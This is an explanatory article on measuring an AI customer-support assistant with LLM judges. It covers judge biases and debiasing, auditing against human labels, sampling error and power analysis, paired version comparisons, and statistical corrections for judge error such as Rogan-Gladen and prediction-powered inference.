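Norman and colleagues had 16 of the judges repeat their evaluations three to five times. Their consistency averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 is perfect repetition. A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict every time, so repeated runs only test its stability. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, at 0.99, but its verdicts also depended most on the order of the two answers.

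The study used English text and a single comparison prompt. It also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the newer models normally do before answering, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

### Biases in judges' scores

When a judge compares two answers, reversing their order can change the verdict, especially if the answers are close in quality. A team can test for this position bias by judging every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% across both orders. The difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order flipped the verdict on 32% of pairs for a very small Qwen model and on 12% to 15% for larger models from the company MiniMax.

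Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the test used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to recognise as ties. Flash did much worse when Norman and colleagues gave it answers that differed, as they would in real use. Position bias doesn't affect scores for single answers, so the support team only has to deal with it when comparing replies from two prompts side by side.

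Length can affect both kinds of scoring. Longer answers are often more thorough, and human raters tend to reward apparent effort, so a model trained on human writing and ratings may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Soumik tested five judges for this bias with 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one was mostly padding. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

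Llama had the strongest length bias in Soumik's test, but when Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between length difference and verdict, it was only 0.001 for Llama and below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik's pairs isolate padding, whereas a correlation across ordinary pairs mixes padding with useful detail. Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias has become small, but they warn against applying their result to other rubrics and tasks. A support team could add a few empty sentences to some failed replies and see whether any of them now pass. If the team has just asked for shorter replies, a length bias would make the new prompt look worse than it is.

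Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared plain-prose and Markdown versions of the same content. Markdown is a notation for headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists may help a reader, and weakest for creative writing.

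To see whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs, with the formatting visible and the two versions in random order, and picked the version they would rather use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The check was very small, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, a support team whose chat window shows plain text should remove the formatting before scoring, since customers will never see it.

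A judge may also give higher marks to text from its own model or related ones, perhaps because the style is familiar. Testing this requires an independent measure of quality, because a model's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert ratings as that measure in a test with nine judges and more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored answers from themselves and related models higher than the quality justified. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which the more capable of 20 models were no less prone to this bias.

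A model can also score its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked answers from 15 models, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored its own answers 0.70 points lower than human experts did, and the others' 0.48 points lower on average. For the support team, bias in either direction matters most when the team switches model suppliers. If both versions of the assistant use the same model with different prompts, a preference for that model will affect both about equally.

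Many judges are also too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models accepted valid items more than 96% of the time but did worse at catching invalid ones. Raw agreement with human ratings can hide this leniency when most answers are good, since a judge that passes everything will still match people on all the good ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends checking how often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones on each line of a rubric. A team can also use those error rates to correct its pass rate.

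### What debiasing recovers

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. One was to judge each pair of answers in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differed. Others had the judge fill in a detailed rubric, reason step by step before deciding, or vote three times. Another combined the rubric, the reasoning and both orders. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human labels. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

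| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

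The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench and made no clear difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best result, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the same method and cost about 15 times as much.

On LLMBar the same method lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points. Much of the drop probably comes from the rule that counts different verdicts in the two orders as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a better answer. Reversing the order alone also lowered all five judges' agreement there. Step-by-step reasoning was safer, since it lowered no judge's agreement on either LLMBar or MT-Bench.

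Better agreement with people did not always mean less bias. With the combined method, Llama agreed with people more often on MT-Bench, but its length bias rose from 0.44 to 0.56. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to 0.28. None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge. Reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it remained large in both.

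Researchers are now trying similar methods on newer models. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two that need no training. One adds a warning about a particular bias to the judge's prompt, and the other has the judge check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats such instructions as changes to the measurement itself, and studies prompts that tell a judge to ignore polish, formatting and length but still choose the better answer when the substance differs. The judge may then call more ties and miss real differences, so a team that adds such an instruction should compare the new verdicts with its human labels again.

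### Whether a judge notices what matters

Most bias tests make a change that shouldn't affect the verdict and check that it doesn't. A judge that passes every answer would do perfectly on all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore add a second test, in which an edit does change what the right verdict is. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on an answer x, and T is an edit, the two measures are:

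S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits that should not change the verdict

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits that should change it

A good judge has a high S and a high R. A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for each. A team can't work out either measure from the other, so it has to test both.

Chen and colleagues tested how seven judges responded to edits when deciding whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cut-offs so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. With those cut-offs, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319).

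The seven judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases than when it became more certain. The difference was 12 percentage points, and every judge showed it. For a support assistant, changing "shoes can be returned within 30 days" to "all items can be returned within 30 days" makes the claim cover more cases, while changing "refunds usually arrive within five days" to "refunds always arrive within five days" makes it more certain. Judges may be less likely to notice the second change, even though the shop might have to keep that promise.

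The low R partly reflects the cut-off, because a more sensitive one would catch more of the important edits but also more of the harmless ones. The edits were also deliberately small, and a missing return deadline may be easier to spot than an extra adverb. The support team can run the same test on its own rubric by taking replies that people have passed, changing the refund period in some, rewording others without altering the meaning, and counting how often the verdict changes in each group.

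The study also found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 60% of the pairs that the researchers checked for length. A judge's agreement with such benchmark labels could therefore come partly from surface features.

### The same judge for different decisions

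A judge can be good enough for one decision and poor at another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a common use of judges, in which an application drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. The study then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

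recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Recovery was 21%, meaning that the judge achieved 21% of the improvement possible from choosing the best draft instead of a random one. If a random draft satisfied 80% of customers and the best draft satisfied 90%, a judge with that recovery would raise satisfaction to about 82%.

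The overall correlation was misleading because prompts differ in difficulty. Replies to easy prompts tend to be better than replies to hard ones, so a judge can get a decent correlation by recognising which prompts are easy. That doesn't help it choose among four replies to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied and the application had to choose between them at random.

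In a separate test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare the replies directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply, which inflated both figures, and the gain did not always carry over to choices among four replies.

Judges tend to be better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single answers, because some of their errors cancel out over many answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the judge's agreement with people on individual answers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.64. Yet it ranked the models in almost the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Biases that favour one system don't cancel out. If the judge favours bullet points and only the new version of the support assistant uses them, adding more questions won't remove that version's advantage.

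A correct ranking also doesn't show whether a version has passed, because a judge could put every answer in the right order but give each one too high a mark. This is why Nagl and colleagues, in their study of German law exams, checked agreement on pass or fail separately from correlation. Whether a version meets the support team's 85% gate depends on where the judge sets the boundary between pass and fail.

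False alarms can be the main difficulty in production monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags pointed to real failures, so analysts spent nearly all their time on good answers. The company softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge, and required several runs to agree before flagging an answer. After that, 49% of flags were correct.

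The 21 judges still caught every case in a test set of severe failures. Those cases were synthetic and deliberately extreme, so the result doesn't show how many milder failures the new rules let through. Missing milder failures may be acceptable for a company that wants to find its worst answers among millions, but the same leniency in a release gate would raise the pass rate.

### When developers tune a prompt to the judge

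Developers usually edit a prompt, check the score and keep the edits that raise it. An edit can raise the score by improving the answers or by adding a feature that the judge overrates, and developers who work this way keep both kinds. Suppose 166 of the support assistant's 200 answers pass, or 83%. A developer tells the assistant to use headings and bullet points, and the judge now passes ten answers that it used to fail. The pass rate rises to 88%, which is high enough to pass the quality gate, but those ten answers still omit the return deadline.

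A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is likely, even without intending it, to choose one that the judge overrates, particularly if the prompts are about equally good. *Your LLM Judge Has a Length Bias, a Position Bias* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes an unnamed team whose new prompt won because its answers were longer, more formatted and more confident. This is an anecdote, but judges overrated the same features in controlled tests.

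The risk may be greater when the application and the judge use similar models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges significantly favoured search systems that used LLMs to rank their results. If the same model chose among the support assistant's drafts and later judged the release, it would be scoring its own choices.

The team can detect this problem by having people rate a sample of answers from before and after a period of tuning, without telling them which is which. If the judge's pass rate has risen and the human raters' has not, the tuning has probably fitted the prompt to the judge. A second judge whose scores developers never see during tuning also helps, but only to the extent that its biases differ from the first judge's. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred Markdown, so many second judges would have rewarded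 the same bullet points.

### Where judges match people

Judges do much better when they have a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked 54 models and three trained experts to decide whether an answer matched a reference fully, partly or not at all. The 1,994 answers came from systems that look up documents to answer questions. The experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.80. By the researchers' criteria, 23 of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and another four agreed with the experts slightly more.

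Some of these models were old or fairly small. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.81, but came last on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests, with 0.27. The questions differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact, but checking an answer against a known one is clearly easier than deciding from scratch which of two answers is correct.

The support team can apply this by writing a reference answer for each of its 200 test questions. The answers will need updating only when the shop's policies change. Live conversations have no reference answers, so the same judge will probably be less accurate in production monitoring than in testing before release.

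The fair standard for a model judge is how well people agree with each other, since no judge can consistently match people who disagree. If a judge differed from each of the German law examiners about as much as they differed from each other, it would be no worse than another examiner. A model judge is also inexpensive enough to run after every edit, and as long as its configuration stays fixed, its scoring won't become more lenient after 40 poor replies.

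### Auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, a news report for IT Brief. Google advises teams to first run the judge several times on the same answers, because large swings in its scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. They should then measure its agreement with human experts, using kappa or a similar statistic. Finally, they should use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two models score the same answer.

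Giving each judge one criterion should help with polished replies that contain errors, since a judge that checks only the refund period is less likely to reward a friendly tone. Repeated runs help find an unclear rubric, but they would not have revealed the position bias of Qwen 3 8B, which was almost perfectly consistent across runs. Norman and colleagues therefore also recommend reversing the order of the answers and testing the judge on at least two datasets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

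Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to only about 1.7. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, for this reason, majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

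*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on human rights cases. The judges agreed with each other much more than the annotators did (an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.14 or less), but their scores followed a pattern of their own and did not match the human consensus. That consensus is a weak standard because the annotators agreed so little. Even so, a team that looked only at the judges' scores could not have seen that people rated the answers differently.

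A team therefore can't replace the human labels in an audit with more models. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends starting with 30 to 50 human-rated examples and adjusting the judge until it consistently agrees with the human ratings. At a pass rate of 87%, a random sample of 50 replies would contain only about six or seven failures, too few to show how often the judge misses bad answers. The support team should add failures it already knows about, such as the replies that left out the return deadline. It should also keep some labelled examples aside for a final test, because a developer can fit the judge prompt too closely to the examples they have seen.

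## What does a measured pass rate say about the true one?

The support assistant's true pass rate is the share of all customers' questions to which it would give an answer that careful human raters find acceptable. Nobody can observe that rate directly. The team measured 174 passes out of 200, or 87%, which may differ from the true rate for two reasons. The 200 questions may happen to be easier or harder than usual, which statisticians call sampling error. The scorer may also pass bad answers or fail good ones. Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a scorer that is too lenient.

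### How far luck can move a score

Suppose for now that the scorer makes no mistakes. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of cases, the standard error gives the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.87 × 0.13 / 200) ≈ 0.024

That is 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 82% to 92%. The 85% threshold lies inside it, so the assistant may have cleared the gate by luck. This is how often different versions would clear it if the team drew new questions at random for each run:

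| True pass rate | Clears the gate with 200 cases | Clears the gate with 800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 82% | 16% | 1% |
| 85% | 55% | 52% |
| 88% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 200 cases, a version whose true rate is 88% fails about 8% of the time, and one whose true rate has fallen to 82% still passes about 16% of the time. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error and makes both mistakes rare. A team can also choose the error rates it will accept and calculate how many cases it needs, which statisticians call a power analysis. Keeping both error rates to 5% takes about 450 cases, which cost roughly $5 to $23 per run with an LLM judge at Commey's prices. A version whose true rate is exactly 85% will pass some runs and fail others, however many cases the team uses.

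Official guidance now recommends such calculations. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis, several trials per question, and a standard error or interval with every result. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, introduced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft also calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

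As a rule of thumb, the network also advises evaluators to tune prompts on 70% to 80% of the cases and keep the rest for the final score. This split would suit the support team badly. With only 50 of its 200 cases left for the final score, the standard error would double to 4.8 points, so the team would do better to write more questions.

### Fixed questions and repeated runs

In practice the team draws its 200 questions at random once and reuses them in every run. If they happen to be hard, an assistant with a true pass rate of 88% may score 84% week after week, and another run won't reveal the problem.

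NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. The standard error above is right for generalized accuracy, which is what matters to customers. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the questions no longer vary. So two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

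Even with fixed questions, a model's answers vary between runs. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 150 maths problems ten times without changing anything, and its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. The standard deviation of the scores was about 1.7 points. The binomial formula gives 3.0 points when each run uses 150 new problems, so variation in the answers accounts for roughly a third of the variance expected with new problems, and the choice of problems accounts for the rest. With the model's randomness setting at zero, only one problem's answer changed over five runs.

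Repeating a run improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy more than the estimate of generalized accuracy. Suppose 168 of the support team's questions always pass, 16 always fail and 16 pass half the time, for an average of 88%. The score typically varies by 1 point between runs, and averaging ten runs cuts that to 0.3. But when the score is used to estimate accuracy on all customers' questions, averaging ten runs only cuts its standard error from 2.3 points to 2.1, because ten answers to one question reveal little about how the assistant would handle another.

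The value of repeats also depends on the task. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One asked questions about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Across repeats, the models answered the table questions more consistently than the logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the logic score, and adding questions would reduce it more for the table score.

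### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A team that needs 200 questions quickly may write 40 and have an LLM reword each one five ways. If the assistant doesn't know the refund period for sale items, it will probably fail all five versions of that question.

The formula for panels of judges also applies here. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, five questions count as only 1.7 independent ones, and the whole suite counts as 67. The standard error rises from 2.4 points to 4.1, so the interval around 87% runs from 79% to 95%. The team can account for this correlation by calculating the standard error from the 40 groups instead of the 200 questions.

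### Comparing two versions on the same questions

The old prompt passed 181 cases and the new one 174, a drop of 3.5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points. But both versions answered the same questions, and most of those gave the same result each time. Only 17 changed, with five answers fixed and twelve broken. If *b* is the number broken and *f* the number fixed, the standard error of the difference is:

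SE = √(b + f − (b − f)² / n) / n = √(17 − 49/200) / 200 ≈ 0.020

Pairing the answers cut the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores from 3.2 points to 2.0. Anthropic explains that a paired comparison removes the variation in question difficulty, and that the reduction in uncertainty grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Even so, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 7.5 points to a gain of 0.5. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 17 changed questions would have been equally likely to improve or get worse, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would happen about 14% of the time. The statistics alone don't prove the new prompt is worse. The twelve broken answers are better evidence, since most leave out the return deadline and the new instruction to be brief is an obvious cause.

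A rule that forbids any drop in the score would block a harmless change nearly half the time. Arnob tested a milder rule that treats a drop of 3 points or more as a regression. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of his ten identical runs differed by at least that much, but a paired test flagged none of them.

However, the paired test had low power and, with one run on 150 problems, could reliably detect only changes of at least about 8 points. Five runs per version lowered that threshold to 3.6 points, and Arnob estimates that 500 problems with ten runs each would lower it to 1.4. Repeats help much more here than in estimating a single version's true rate, because comparing versions on the same questions cancels out the questions' difficulty and leaves mostly the randomness of the answers. The experiment covered one small, old model, so another application would need its own test with nothing changed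 between versions.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

A judge's errors have a different effect on the pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it fails. The judge's passes are a mixture of good answers it recognised and bad answers it missed. If θ is the true pass rate, then on average:

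observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, so that it passes nearly all the good answers and half the bad ones. Here is what happens, on average, when the assistant's true rate falls from 88% to 78%:

| True pass rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 167.2 of 176 | 12 of 24 | 89.6% |
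| 78% | 148.2 of 156 | 22 of 44 | 85.1% |

The assistant now gives nearly twice as many bad answers, yet on average it still passes the 85% gate. When the true rate falls by ten points, the observed rate falls by only 4.5. The ratio of the observed fall to the true fall is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

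Raw agreement would hide the problem, since this judge still matches people on about 90% of answers when the true rate is 88%.

Errors can also lower the score. A strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 would give an assistant with a true pass rate of 90% an average score of 77%. The team would hold back a good product and might spend weeks fixing acceptable answers.

### Code misclassifies answers too

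The formula applies to any scorer, including a program that rejects correct answers. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding problems from open-source projects, each with tests that run on the model's proposed fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

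The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed. A flawless programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score little more than 84% and fail an 85% gate. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". The page also includes an earlier, lower estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors.

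Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written them. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. The allowance was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted.

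Some of the rejections concerned style, so those fixes may still have worked, as the tests indicated. A test that accurately measures whether code runs correctly may be a poor measure of whether a project would accept it. The AI models also had no chance to revise their work, whereas human contributors normally do.

METR found that the tests wrongly rejected fixes much less often than OpenAI's audit might suggest. The maintainers also reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a fix for only one of those problems. The sample is small, and the result doesn't rule out faulty tests, because a faulty test can reject a fix that is also wrong for other reasons.

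OpenAI's February article recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes through. A code-based quality gate, like an LLM judge, therefore needs people to read a sample of both its passes and its failures.

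### Correcting the score

A team that knows its scorer's error rates can turn the formula around:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the lenient judge, an observed rate of 87% gives an estimated true rate of (0.87 − 0.50) / 0.45, or about 82%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which misclassify patients in the same two ways.

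The team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. If the calibration set has *m₁* acceptable answers and *m₀* unacceptable ones, and *q₁* and *q₀* are the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

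[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term is the sampling error from the test suite, and the other two are the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. The denominator is the square of Youden's *J*, so a poor judge magnifies all three. The full method also makes small adjustments for limited samples. These are its results for the support assistant's observed rate of 87%, when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and 60% of the calibration answers are acceptable:

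| Judge's specificity | Human labels | Corrected pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 82% | 66% to 100% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 82% | 69% to 93% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 91% | 83% to 100% |

With the lenient judge and 100 labels, the interval is too wide to use. Replacing the judge with one that catches 90% of bad answers narrows the interval more than collecting 300 extra labels does. Even with the better judge, the interval still includes the 85% threshold, so the team would need more test cases and more labels to be confident that the assistant meets the threshold.

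Lee and colleagues checked their method in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates. Its intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw judge scores almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Its intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

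The choice of calibration answers also affects the interval's width. Most of the support assistant's answers are good, so a small error in the sensitivity estimate affects many of them, while the judge's specificity is harder to estimate because its verdicts on bad answers vary more. Under Lee and colleagues' approximate rule, a set of 100 calibration answers for the lenient judge should contain about 68 acceptable answers and 32 unacceptable ones. If the team adds known failures to reach 32, it should not pick only obvious ones, because the judge would catch those more often than typical failures and its specificity would look too high.

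Sometimes the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. If people rated 100 random answers and passed 87 of them, the interval would run from about 80% to 94%, far narrower than the 66% to 100% in the table. Using the same 100 labels to correct a judge gives a narrower interval than this only if the judge is accurate enough. At a true pass rate of 88%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.92 for both, even if it can score an unlimited number of answers.

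None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their version of this condition, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did. The correction also treats human labels as the truth, so it cannot remove errors that the raters share.

### Using one model's correction for another

A team can save on human labels by estimating the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later version, but only if those rates stay the same from one version's answers to the next.

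Suppose the old prompt has a true pass rate of 88%, and the judge rejects 70% of its bad answers. The new prompt's true rate is 86%, but its replies are more polished, and the judge rejects only 50% of the bad ones. If the judge passes 95% of good answers from either prompt (a sensitivity of 0.95), the observed pass rates are 87.2% for the old prompt and 88.7% for the new one. Correcting both with the old prompt's error rates gives 88.0% and 90.3%. The correction widens the new prompt's apparent lead from 1.5 points to 2.3, even though its true pass rate is 2 points lower.

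Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
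|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One correction for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was 5 points ahead, and the interval excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the verdicts on Gemma carried so little information, a separate correction gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead threefold.

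The maths result is more worrying for a gate, because the models were almost tied and the warning signs were mild. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. A team could reasonably have used the same correction for both models, and it would then have declared Qwen the clear winner. Fiedler got similar results with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when either looks bad.

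Both judges in this study were poor at the task, and two subjects are too few to estimate how often a shared correction will fail. The support team probably faces the greatest risk when it switches to another model or changes the style of the replies, since either could affect which mistakes the judge makes.

### Combining many judge scores with few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from human ratings and uses the judge to adjust them. Say the support team samples 2,000 live conversations, and the judge passes 89% of them. People then rate a random 200 of those conversations and pass 86%. The judge passes 91% of the same 200, which is 2 points more than it passed overall, so the 200 were probably a little better than average. The method lowers the human figure to allow for that:

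estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate on the sample)

In the original method, λ is 1 and the estimate is 84%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the human ones, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate stays near 86%, so a bad judge does little harm.

The number of human labels the judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. If the judge has scored many more answers than people have, an estimate from *m* labels with the best λ is about as precise as one from m / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. At a true pass rate of 88%, the lenient judge's correlation is about 0.48, so 100 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 130 without it. For a judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, the correlation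 is 0.77, and 100 labels give about the same precision as 245.

The International Network's guidance suggests considering prediction-powered inference when an LLM judge does the scoring. This method requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those the team wants to measure, such as answers from live conversations. If the team adds known failures to its calibration set, the estimate becomes biased, as Lee and colleagues showed in a simulation where the share of acceptable answers differed between the calibration and test sets. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed accurate in that simulation because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, so it suits a calibration set with extra failures.

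Prediction-powered inference generally also needs new labels for each version of the assistant. The Rogan–Gladen correction would let the team reuse its old labels, but people would still have to rate some of the new version's answers to check whether the judge makes the same mistakes as before.

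## What does an average score hide?

A pass rate is an average over all the test cases, so it can rise while one group of customers gets worse answers. Suppose 80% of the support assistant's questions are routine, such as when a parcel will arrive, and 20% are disputes about charges or refunds. A new version does better on the routine questions and worse on the disputes:

| | Share of questions | Old version passes | New version passes |
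|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Disputes | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 88.0% | 88.4% |

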